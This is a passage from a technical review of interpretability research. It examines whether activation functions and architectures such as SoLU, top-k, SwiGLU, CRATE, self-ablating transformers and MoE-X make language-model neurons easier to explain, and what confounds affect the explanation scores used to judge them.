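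Matching on loss alone isn't enough either, because the slower design needs more training to reach the same loss, and its neurons may change during the extra training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked the components that let a model complete, for example, "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" when both names have already appeared. Individual components changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Most of these components are attention heads, not neurons, but if neurons change similarly, their scores could drift even when the model solves a task in the same way. The components were more stable in larger models, so a difference in the amount of training could matter more for small ones.

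Comparing models at equal training compute does not separate the effect of size from that of training time. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much as a large one trained on little. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separated the two factors in models that the company trains to route predictions through more than 33,000 labelled concepts. Larger models were better at detecting the labelled concepts and keeping them apart from others, while more training text brought the models' concepts closer to their human labels. Formulas based on compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation in the company's four measures. Formulas with separate terms for parameters and tokens explained 62% to 94%, though part of that gain is automatic because they have more adjustable constants.

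Guide Labs was studying its own product, and none of its four measures is an explanation score. All four improved with compute, the opposite of OpenAI's result for neurons, but Guide Labs' models had learned from labelled concepts throughout training. The study is still a good reason to treat model size and training text as separate variables.

Some designs never reach the ordinary model's loss, because making neurons easier to interpret can make a model's predictions worse. The fairest baseline is then an ordinary model with the same loss, either an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model. These two baselines may have different scores, so both are worth testing. A researcher can also score several checkpoints of each design, as Bai and Ma did for their CRATE architecture, and compare the curves of score against loss.

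## Experiments with activation functions

The cleanest way to test whether a design makes neurons easier to understand is to train two models of the same size on the same text and change only the activation function. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022, a year before explanation scores existed, with models of up to 50 billion parameters. They replaced the usual activation function with SoLU and had people judge neurons from both kinds of model.

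### How SoLU works

GELU scales each neuron's input without regard to the others. SoLU scales it with softmax, which turns a whole list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

For a layer of four neurons with inputs (4, 3, 1, 0), GELU gives activations of about (4.0, 3.0, 0.8, 0), and SoLU gives about (2.8, 0.8, 0.03, 0). With SoLU, the second neuron's activation falls from three quarters of the largest to about a quarter, and the third's falls almost to zero.

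SoLU also shrinks features that are spread over several neurons. The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is nearly as long as before, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long. A feature has more influence on the layer's output if it has a neuron to itself, which favors aligning features with neurons during training.

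### The blind ratings

Annotators judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64. In the models with 1 to 40 layers, they judged about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%.

With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of a difference between two shares is about 9 percentage points. The 25-point gain is convincing because it appears at four model sizes, which reduces the standard error to between 4 and 5 points. The 9-point gain at 64 layers could be chance, and part of the drop from 25 points could be too. Elhage and colleagues treat the drop as real and suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent ideas too sophisticated to recognise in a minute or two.

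The gain also varied by annotator. It was about 20 points for the two more lenient annotators and 40 for the strictest, although all three found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. The annotators also saw few examples of text that fitted a pattern without activating the neuron. They could therefore mistake a neuron that fires on only some uses of "apple" for one that fires on all of them. Top-and-random scoring has the same weakness with broad descriptions.

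### The extra LayerNorm

SoLU on its own made the models much worse at predicting text. They performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the largest models lost the most performance. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the activations with an extra LayerNorm directly after SoLU. The SoLU models then performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. They did somewhat better than ordinary models on arithmetic and somewhat worse on trivia questions.

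The repair probably works in part by undoing what SoLU does. Inputs of (4, 4, 0, 0) give SoLU activations of about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), while inputs of (1, 1, 0, 0) give about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so both become (1, 1, −1, −1), and the later layers receive the same vector even though the second set of activations was about a fifth as large. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore pass through SoLU as weak activations and come out of the LayerNorm at full strength.

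The annotators had judged the activations before the LayerNorm, where such features are hard to see. To look for these features, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body, by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, but Elhage and colleagues got the same impression from other neurons they looked at. They concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to interpret by hiding others, but still considered it an improvement overall.

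A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the LayerNorm, but this estimate is rough because it uses only 60 neurons per model.

A more basic problem with scoring neurons is that two models that behave identically can get different explanation scores, depending on where in the calculation the researcher reads the activation. The LayerNorm removes any common scale factor, so the denominator of the softmax in SoLU has no effect on the model's output. Replacing SoLU with x · exp(x) in a finished model would leave every prediction the same but change the recorded activations. Suppose a neuron's input is 3 on two different tokens. On the first, the other three neurons in its layer have inputs of 0, and on the second, two of them also have inputs of 3. The neuron's SoLU activations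 are 2.6 and 1.0, but with x · exp(x) they are 60.3 on both tokens. A simulator that predicted equal activity on the two tokens would be right about the x · exp(x) version but wrong about the SoLU version.

The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SoLU models are uncommon and that this limits an explanation method built on them. The method draws graphs of the token sequences that activate a neuron.

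### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI was the first to test activation functions with explanation scores. Its summary of the 2023 work lists changing the subject model's architecture as one way to raise scores, and reports that training models with different activation functions improved them. Bills and colleagues credit Gabriel Goh with suggesting "the sparse activation function", so at least one of the functions was meant to be sparse. The summary doesn't give firing rates, training losses or the size of the improvement. It supports the claim that the choice of activation function can raise scores, but not that scores rise steadily with sparsity or that they can be raised without making the model perform worse.

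The new activation functions may have made the neurons easier to understand, but the scores alone don't establish this. A sparser function also makes neurons fire less often, which can by itself raise or lower a score. The features that are harder to describe may also have moved somewhere the score does not measure, as Elhage and colleagues suspect happened with SoLU.

### Telling a real gain from a change in density

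A researcher can separate the effect of how often neurons fire from a change in what they represent by making the ordinary model's neurons look sparse without retraining it. The pipeline records the model's activations, then sets all but the strongest to zero, so that its neurons appear to fire as rarely as the sparse model's. The explainer and simulator then work from the edited record.

Suppose the ordinary model scores 0.15 and the sparse one 0.25. If leaving weak activations out of the test raises the ordinary model's score to 0.24, that change accounts for nearly all of the gap, since the model's neurons are the same as before. If the score rises only to 0.16, the sparse model's neurons do respond to things that are easier to describe.

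*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides evidence that this edit could matter a great deal. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. In the later layers of several open models, many transcoder features were near copies of individual neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy fired about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts, so it was roughly the neuron with its weaker activations removed.

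Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether an evaluator could tell apart texts that activate different units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on texts from the strongest activations, but clearly worse on texts from the whole range of activations. Much of what makes an ordinary neuron look uninterpretable is therefore in its weaker activations, so any activation function that removes them will tend to raise the score.

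Removing weak activations is a real gain in interpretability only if the model can work without them. One way to test this is to set them to zero while the model runs and measure how its predictions change. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest activations in each layer reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than its average value would have. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear correction to the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's predictions than those of a version with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. The weak activations do affect the ordinary model, but a linear correction can make up for much of what they contribute to its predictions.

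To check for hidden features in a SoLU model, one can score the activations after the LayerNorm as well as before it. If the advantage over GELU exists only before the LayerNorm, the model is still using the features that are hard to describe. An exact top-k rule leaves no weak activations for the LayerNorm to amplify, but the model can still spread features over combinations of the active neurons or move them into the attention layers, or it may fail to learn them. If it fails to learn them, its loss should be higher, so the missing training losses matter a great deal for OpenAI's result.

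It would also help to run a small scorer trained with the description left blank, as in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. If the sparse model's activations are easier to predict even for this scorer, some of the sparse model's advantage does not come from how well language can describe its neurons.

Firing rates change during training, which complicates matching them. *Sparsing Law* (2024) found that models with ReLU become sparser as they train on more text, while models with SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU, become denser. The density gap between the two therefore widens with training, and a threshold that equalises their firing rates at one checkpoint will no longer do so at a later one.

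### A top-k model with matched baselines

In October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues published a comparison that includes several controls missing from OpenAI's summary. They trained 35 five-layer models on the same children's stories in the same order, varying the width of the MLP layers and the number of neurons, k, that may fire at once. The models with this limit apply a top-k rule after ReLU, while the ordinary models use ReLU alone.

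GPT-4o mini described 100 neurons per model and scored each description by detection, predicting from the description which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Ten of the examples did, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Ordinary, same loss as top-k | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
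| Ordinary, same width as top-k | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Top-k, 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The top-k model's lead over the ordinary model with the same loss is 0.26. The ordinary model with the same width closes about 0.06 of that gap, which suggests that extra neurons help a little and the top-k rule accounts for most of the rest. The gain is not free, since the top-k model needs eight times as many neurons per layer to reach the same loss. Across all 35 models, a simple formula fits the loss well:

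loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · k^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layer divided by 256. According to this fit, tightening k from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider would compensate.

Scoring each neuron on equal numbers of active and inactive examples removes the most direct effect of density, but the inactive examples are still easier for neurons that rarely fire. Random text that leaves such a neuron inactive seldom resembles the text that activates it, whereas a neuron that fires on a third of all tokens is inactive on plenty of text that resembles its triggers. This difference could account for some of the 0.2 lead over the ordinary model of the same width. Keeping only the eight largest of the ordinary model's recorded activations on each token, then scoring it again, would show how much.

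A separate experiment suggests that the neurons also differ in meaning. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary, dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the top-k model's sparse layers of 8,192. They measured which sparse neurons tend to be active when a given dense neuron is. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which help predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". This analysis involved no explainer or simulator, so the result can't be an artefact of the scoring. However, the dense layer had only an eighth as many neurons, which would force some of them to combine roles under any activation function.

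Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for every one, such as planning verbs or loud noises. They are more sceptical of SoLU, whose soft suppression they say can mask a polysemantic neuron instead of removing it. But their evidence comes from very small models, whose neurons mostly respond to surface patterns and simple story conventions. SoLU's advantage was also large in small models and shrank at 64 layers, so the top-k rule's lead may not hold in larger models. All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the intervals in the table do not cover variation between training runs.

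### Sparsity at a larger scale

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained larger models on about 20 billion tokens of web text. They applied a top-k rule to the output of every layer except the last two, keeping 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 values, so the units they studied are coordinates of the running vector rather than MLP neurons.

The sparse models were substantially worse at predicting text. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 11.76 to 14.96 in the 24-layer model with 1,024 coordinates. With 2,048 coordinates it rose from 9.33 to 11.63, so the sparse model did only about as well as an ordinary one half as wide. Some benchmark scores held up, but accuracy on the easier set of ARC, a collection of school science questions, fell from 56% to 31% in the narrower model and from 64% to 33% in the wider one. Takahashi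 and colleagues nevertheless describe performance as largely intact.

Instead of explanation scores, Takahashi and colleagues used token entropy, which measures how widely a unit's activation is spread over the vocabulary. If p(d) is the share of a unit's total activation that falls on token d, its entropy is

H = −Σ p(d) · log p(d)

A unit that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. The sparse models' units had entropies of 6 to 7, while those of the ordinary models mostly ranged from 8 to 9.5. This measure is less sensitive to density than a correlation is. Given enough text, a unit that fired at random would spread its activation in proportion to how common each token is, however rarely it fired.

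However, entropy measures how selective a unit is for tokens, which is different from whether it has one meaning. A unit that fires only on "Monday" and "carburettor" has very low entropy but is polysemantic, while a unit that fires throughout any text about football has high entropy but a single clear meaning. Takahashi and colleagues added a second measure, based on how similar a unit's preferred tokens are, which helps with the first case but not the second. Scoring a description with a simulator could handle both, so explanation scores for the same models would usefully complement these measures.

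Few other experiments have used OpenAI's method on models with a sparse activation rule. *Self-Ablating Transformers* reports one that uses a top-k rule keeping two units.

### Gated neurons and their four sign cases

GPT-2 XL, SoLU models and Korznikov's models all have one input weight vector per neuron. Many newer models have two. In SwiGLU, which Llama uses, a neuron computes a gate value g and an input value u from the vector that reaches the layer, using separate weights, and its activation is

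a = Swish(g) · u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + exp(−g))

Swish is another name for SiLU. GEGLU, which Google's Gemma models use, replaces Swish with GELU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that the gate g and the input u can each be positive or negative, so a single neuron has four kinds of activation. The activations for a gate of 2 or −2 and an input of 3 or −3 are as follows.

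| Gate g | Input u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.7 |

A positive gate lets through strong activations of either sign. A negative gate allows only weak ones, because Swish never falls below about −0.28.

Gerstner and Schütze built a tool that shows examples for each combination of gate and input signs, and used it to examine a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model. The neuron's output weights point towards "again". On 20 million tokens of text, 68% of its activations had a positive gate and a negative input, and the strongest of these tended to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both values were positive, the strongest activations followed no obvious pattern. The neuron's meaning was clearest when both were negative, which happened on 17% of tokens. The strongest of these activations came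 where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once".

A standard scoring pipeline would probably miss this. It gives the explainer the texts with the highest activations, and for this neuron those come from the case with no obvious pattern. The activations related to "again" are also positive but weaker, so they would rarely appear among the top examples and would have little effect on the correlation. The neuron would get a low score even though one of its four cases is easy to describe. Gerstner and Schütze chose this single neuron to demonstrate their tool, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is.

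Shabalin and Piotrowski split each gated neuron into two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. When the gate is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product

g · u = [ (u + g)² − (u − g)² ] / 4

A large positive product requires u + g to be large, and a large negative one requires u − g to be far from zero. These two quantities correspond to directions in the layer's input that Shabalin and Piotrowski found to be roughly perpendicular. Strong positive and strong negative activations therefore respond to largely unrelated patterns, and there is little reason to expect one description to cover both. Splitting by sign works well for strong activations, but it would still group the OLMo neuron's "again" cases with its unexplained positive ones.

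### Negative activations in the score

Pipelines modelled on OpenAI's do not usually show negative activations to the explainer. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which rescales activations much as OpenAI does, maps every negative value to 0. This loses nothing for ReLU and very little for GELU, which never falls below about −0.17, but it can erase half of a gated neuron's activity.

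When an activation function produces negative values, a neuron's score depends on whether the pipeline sets them to zero in the true activations before computing the correlation. Suppose a rarely active neuron fires equally often and equally strongly in both directions, and the simulator predicts every positive firing perfectly and zero everywhere else. If the pipeline keeps the negative values, the positive firings account for only half of the variance and the score is about √0.5, or 0.71. If it sets them to zero, the score is 1. This implementation choice would change the score by 0.29, which is more than most gaps that researchers report between architectures.

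Comparing a GELU model with a gated one therefore requires an explicit rule for handling positive and negative activations. The most informative option is to score the positive and negative halves of each gated neuron separately. This doubles the number of units and makes each one sparser than the original neuron, so the comparison again needs matched firing rates. The same problem affects comparisons between older and newer models, such as GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, whose neurons differ in type as well as number.

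The activation function can also change how many neurons matter. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained networks of 4,096 neurons with four activation functions and counted how many neurons accounted for 99.9% of the total importance. The count was about 3,880 with ReLU, 430 with GELU, 410 with ReGLU (a gated form of ReLU), and 250 with SwiGLU. Removing the other neurons from the SwiGLU network raised its error only from 0.0051 to 0.0052. The study did not compute explanation scores, and its networks are not language models. But if neurons in language models behave similarly, an unweighted average of explanation scores over a SwiGLU layer would mostly describe neurons that the model hardly uses, while in a ReLU layer nearly all the neurons being averaged would contribute.

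## Two architectures built for interpretability and scored against a baseline

Some researchers have gone further than swapping an activation function. They redesigned the network to make its neurons easier to understand, then used explanation scores to check whether the redesign worked. Bai and Ma did this with CRATE, comparing it with GPT-2 at five sizes. *Self-Ablating Transformers* reports a smaller comparison, between an ordinary model and one that learned to switch off most of its own units.

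### The sparse-coding block in CRATE

Bai and Ma adapted CRATE (short for "coding rate transformer") from an image classifier. The classifier's designers had derived every layer from one mathematical objective, which rewards compact representations with few active units. Attention pulls related tokens towards shared directions, and a sparse-coding block replaces the MLP.

If z is the vector that reaches this block, the block approximates the list of activations a, none of them negative, that minimises

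½‖z − Da‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here D is a matrix of learned weights with one column, or direction, for each neuron. The first term is small when the active neurons' directions add up to something close to z, and the second penalises large activations. This is nearly the aim of an SAE, but CRATE approximates the solution inside the language model itself, in two steps:

a⁽¹⁾ = ReLU(ηDᵀz − ηλ)

a⁽²⁾ = ReLU(a⁽¹⁾ + ηDᵀ(z − Da⁽¹⁾) − ηλ)

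The step size η and the penalty λ are both 0.1. In the first step, each neuron's activation depends on how well its direction matches z. The second step computes the remainder z − Da⁽¹⁾, the part of z that the active neurons have not accounted for, and raises the activations of neurons whose directions match it. Neurons with similar directions therefore compete, since each shrinks the remainder available to the others. The block outputs Da⁽²⁾, and Bai and Ma score the entries of a⁽²⁾ as the neurons' activations.

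CRATE differs from GPT-2 in several other ways. It uses a single matrix, D, in place of both W₁ and W₂, so each neuron writes to the running vector in the same direction it reads from. The block's output replaces the running vector, whereas an MLP's output is added to it. The attention part uses one matrix where GPT-2 uses three. A difference in scores could come from any of these changes, so it would not show that sparse coding was responsible.

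Surprisingly, CRATE's neurons are active more often than GPT-2's. Bai and Ma explain that CRATE's activations must encode the whole running vector, while GPT-2's encode only what the MLP adds to it.

### Scores at five sizes

The models with one, two and three layers have 512 neurons per layer, and those with six and twelve layers have 3,072. Bai and Ma trained them on the Pile, a large public collection of text, using 160 billion tokens for the twelve-layer models and 100 billion for the rest. Mistral 7B wrote the descriptions and Llama 2 7B simulated the activations. The last two columns of the table use Bai and Ma's version of Anthropic's method, with excerpts of at most eight tokens.

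| Layers | CRATE, top-and-random | GPT-2, top-and-random | CRATE, random-only | GPT-2, random-only | CRATE, short excerpts | GPT-2, short excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

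These scores are correlations multiplied by 100. The paper marks them as percentages in its detailed tables and gives scores for single neurons as fractions, such as 0.44. A score of 8.05 is a correlation of about 0.08, or less than 1% of the variance. The highest average in the table is 0.142, for the one-layer GPT-2. For both architectures, the typical description predicts almost nothing about its neuron.

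CRATE scores below the baseline with one layer and above it at every larger size under all three scoring variants. Its lead is clear from two to six layers, but at twelve layers it is tiny except under random-only scoring.

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 103%" comes from the six-layer models under random-only scoring (6.36 against 3.14). But in the same table, CRATE's random-only score is 256% higher than GPT-2's at two layers and 515% higher at three. Percentages are a poor summary because GPT-2's scores are close to zero. The 515% improvement is a gain of 0.07 in correlation, and the 103% improvement is a gain of 0.03. At twelve layers, the gain under top-and-random scoring is less than 0.005.

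Bai and Ma attribute the wide gap in random-only scores to CRATE's neurons not firing on irrelevant text. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that CRATE's neurons fire more often. More frequent firing could produce such a gap by itself. For example, a simulator that correctly predicts 15% of a neuron's firings and wrongly predicts firing on 5% of the other tokens would score 0.126 for a neuron that fires on one token in ten, and 0.063 for one that fires on one in fifty.

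The paper also reports a variance for each average and concludes that CRATE is "more steady" than GPT-2. Calculating the variance across each model's layer scores gives the same figures, so they measure how much the layers of a single model differ. They don't show how much a model's average would change with retraining.

### Layers and simulators

In the six-layer models, CRATE's lead comes from the layers between the first and the last. GPT-2 scores higher in the first layer, at 13.7 against 10.5, but by the fourth layer its score has fallen to 0.6, while CRATE's is 8.0. GPT-2 also scores higher in the last layer, which Bai and Ma leave out for the six- and twelve-layer models but include for the smaller ones. To justify this, they cite an earlier observation that CRATE's last layer is biased towards the training task. Including the last layer would reduce CRATE's six-layer lead from 2.6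 to 1.9.

Bai and Ma also ran top-and-random scoring with Llama 2 70B to test whether a small simulator was good enough. The table averages their layer scores, excluding the last layer of the six-layer models.

| Layers | CRATE, 7B simulator | GPT-2, 7B simulator | CRATE, 70B simulator | GPT-2, 70B simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 7.75 | 4.35 | 7.25 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 8.97 | 4.37 | 8.1 | 6.53 |
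| 6 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 8.26 | 5.56 |

Bai and Ma conclude that the choice of simulator doesn't affect the comparison. The order of the averages is the same, but with the better simulator CRATE's lead almost disappears at two layers and shrinks by about two thirds at three. Much of the apparent advantage in these small models came from the other simulator being worse at applying the descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. The six-layer lead is more reliable, since it was slightly larger with the better simulator.

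### Long and short excerpts

Bai and Ma also trained SAEs on the one-, two- and three-layer models, with 16 features per neuron. The table gives averages over all six layers of these models. The short-excerpt figure for GPT-2's SAE features comes from the total gain the paper reports.

| Scoring variant | GPT-2 neurons | CRATE neurons | GPT-2 SAE features | CRATE SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
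| Random-only | 2.8 | 7.3 | 2.5 | not given |
| Top-and-random | 4.7 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Short excerpts | 10.4 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 16.9 |

On long excerpts, CRATE's neurons score higher than SAE features trained on GPT-2. On short excerpts, the SAE features score higher, by a larger margin. The ranking therefore depends on which variant a researcher runs. Bai and Ma say the SAE features do poorly on long excerpts because they are inactive on nearly 99% of tokens, which fits the effects of density and excerpt length described earlier.

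The SAE trained on CRATE supports this explanation. Replacing CRATE's neurons with SAE features lowers the top-and-random score from 7.9 to 6.2 and raises the short-excerpt score from 11.1 to 16.9. The language model is the same in both cases, so whether the replacement seems to make it easier to understand depends on which score is used.

Bai and Ma infer from these SAEs that CRATE's original representation was already better than GPT-2's, because CRATE gains less from an SAE. On short excerpts, however, the gains are similar, at about 5.8 and 6.4 points. SAE features from the two models also score nearly the same. This suggests that the two models' features are about equally easy to describe, and that CRATE at most aligns them slightly better with individual neurons.

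Researchers can change a neuron's activation directly in both CRATE and GPT-2, without the reconstruction error that an SAE introduces and without training an SAE for each layer, which takes between four hours and a day on a GPU. This practical advantage over SAE features doesn't depend on scores, but it isn't a reason to prefer CRATE to GPT-2.

### Controls for loss and parameter count

CRATE is worse than GPT-2 at predicting text. Its losses at one, two and three layers are 4.06, 3.55 and 3.46, while GPT-2's are 3.83, 3.23 and 3.11, so even the three-layer CRATE does worse than the two-layer GPT-2. CRATE's neurons might be easier to describe only because the model has learned less.

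Bai and Ma offer two arguments against this. A CRATE checkpoint from halfway through training has a higher loss and a lower score than the finished model, and the one-layer CRATE has a higher loss and a lower score than the two-layer one. These comparisons show that a higher loss doesn't always raise the score within CRATE, but they don't show what GPT-2 would score at CRATE's loss. Among the smallest GPT-2 models, by contrast, the one-layer model has the highest loss and the highest score.

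The published figures allow a rough comparison at similar loss. The one-layer and two-layer GPT-2 models have losses of 3.83 and 3.23, and the losses of the two-layer and three-layer CRATE models fall between them. With the 70B simulator, these GPT-2 models score 13.4 and 7.1, while the CRATE models score 7.25 and 8.1, near the bottom of that range. With the 7B simulator, the CRATE scores are near the top of the GPT-2 range. The comparison is inconclusive because the models differ in depth, but it gives no clear sign that CRATE scores higher at equal loss. Scoring an earlier checkpoint of GPT-2 would be a better test. Bai and Ma had such checkpoints, which they used to track how GPT-2's sparsity changed during training.

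Their control for parameter count is more convincing. The twelve-layer CRATE and the six-layer GPT-2 both have about 81 million parameters, and CRATE scores higher under all three variants, with 6.8 against 5.4 on top-and-random scoring. Parameter count alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although CRATE's greater depth might.

The smallest models have similar total parameter counts but layers of different sizes. The one-layer CRATE has 6.54 million parameters and the one-layer GPT-2 has 6.64 million, but about 6.4 million in each belong to the table that turns tokens into vectors. CRATE's layer has only about half as many parameters as GPT-2's. To find out what sparse coding contributes, one could put the sparse-coding block into an otherwise ordinary GPT-2, or give GPT-2 a single shared matrix in each MLP layer, and score those models too.

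### Self-ablating transformers

*Self-Ablating Transformers* describes a design much closer to an ordinary transformer. During training, the network learns which of its attention and MLP units to keep on. A k-winner-takes-all rule keeps on the k units with the highest selection values, and the rest contribute nothing. This is meant to push the network to concentrate each piece of work in a few units. The rule is used only during training, whereas a top-k activation function is a permanent part of the model.

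The experiments used models of about 3 million parameters trained on TinyStories, the collection of children's stories that Korznikov and colleagues also used. The self-ablating model had a mean explanation score of 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary one. Both scores are far above CRATE's, but the text and the pipeline are different, so the gap is weak evidence about the architectures.

The self-ablating model's perplexity was 6.66, 16% higher than the ordinary model's 5.73. The paper has no ordinary baseline with the same loss. Among Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary models, the narrower ones had both higher losses and lower scores. If that holds here, an ordinary model made small enough to match the self-ablating model's loss would probably score below 0.41. One matched by stopping its training early might behave differently.

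Only one configuration received an explanation score. It keeps two units on and chooses the units for all layers together rather than layer by layer. If self-ablation caused the improvement, we would expect scores to change in some regular way as k changes, but a single configuration can't show whether they do.

The score also has no error bars, and scoring noise could matter for a gap of 0.05. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the gap between Pythia and Apertus varied by more than 0.05 from one draw of texts to another.

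Three other measures favour the self-ablating model. Smaller groups of components account for its behaviour on a test task, an SAE needs fewer active features to represent its activations, and graphs of the token patterns that activate its neurons suggest that the neurons are more specialised. This agreement is useful because differences between designs often disappear under another measure. On Pythia, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation scores but by only 0.01 in fuzzing scores. The agreement makes it less likely that the higher score is a quirk of the simulator, but it doesn't rule out a lucky training run, which could affect every measure of the same model.

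The paper's subtitle is "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity", but its sparsity figure is hard to interpret. The figure is an L1 norm, a sum of absolute values. The paper defines it as a normalised sum of the model's weights but elsewhere refers to the norms of activations. Neither version measures how often neurons fire. For example, the lists (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same L1 norm, although the first has one active entry and the second has four. The reported loss of sparsity therefore doesn't show that the self-ablating model's neurons fire more often, and we can't tell whether a change in how often they fire contributed to the higher score.

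### Mixture-of-experts models

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tested several architectures on a task where researchers know in advance what the neurons might represent. They trained eight-layer models to predict the characters in written records of chess games. The position of the pieces is known at every point in a game, so researchers can check without an explainer or simulator whether a neuron fires exactly when, say, a knight stands on a particular square.

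MoE-X replaces each MLP layer with eight smaller MLPs, called experts. A router picks two experts for each token, so the layer behaves like one wide MLP in which most neurons are off. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models, such as the Switch Transformer, also work this way. MoE-X adds ReLU inside the experts and a router that favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

In the table, coverage is the best F1 that any single neuron achieves in detecting a board property, averaged over many properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons' activity reveals the full position.

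| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| GELU (ordinary) | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |

The losses are close, so differences in loss are unlikely to explain these results. SoLU, which human raters had favoured on ordinary text, scored below the GELU model it was meant to improve on. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support. But chess is a narrow test, and a neuron gets no credit for representing something sensible that isn't on the chosen list of board properties.

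MoE-X may lead in coverage because it has more neurons. Yang and colleagues matched the number of neurons available for each token, 4,096, but MoE-X's eight experts give it 16,384 in the layer. Coverage uses the best neuron for each property, and the best of 16,384 will tend to score higher than the best of 4,096 even if the neurons are no clearer on average. The Switch Transformer has the same number of neurons as MoE-X and nearly the same coverage, without any design choices aimed at interpretability. The change to ReLU mainly helped reconstruction, which rose from 0.734 to 0.829 before the new router was added. It also cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

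Yang and colleagues then trained models on web text and used detection to score 1,000 units from one layer of each. The small MoE-X did about as well as SAE features from the small GPT-2, and the medium MoE-X did better. MoE-X also had lower perplexity than GPT-2 at both sizes, so the main objection to CRATE and self-ablation doesn't apply to it. But the small MoE-X uses 180 million parameters per token, compared with 124 million for the small GPT-2, and has many more in total. The medium MoE-X uses 555 million per token, so its lead over SAE features from the small GPT-2 can't be attributed to the design alone.

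Two studies also link sparse designs to higher automated scores. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores whole experts and finds the highest scores in the model that uses the smallest share of its experts per token, but the three models it compares also differ in size and developer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scores individual weights and classifies roughly 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models as robustly interpretable, compared with about 1% in a dense model.

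### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the text in random order, so two models with the same architecture and data will differ if their random seeds differ. To attribute a difference in scores to the architecture, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary between such models. Neither Bai and Ma nor *Self-Ablating Transformers* reports scores from repeated training runs. CRATE outscored its baseline at four model sizes, which partly makes up for this because chance is less likely to produce several wins than one, but there is no similar evidence for the self-ablating model.

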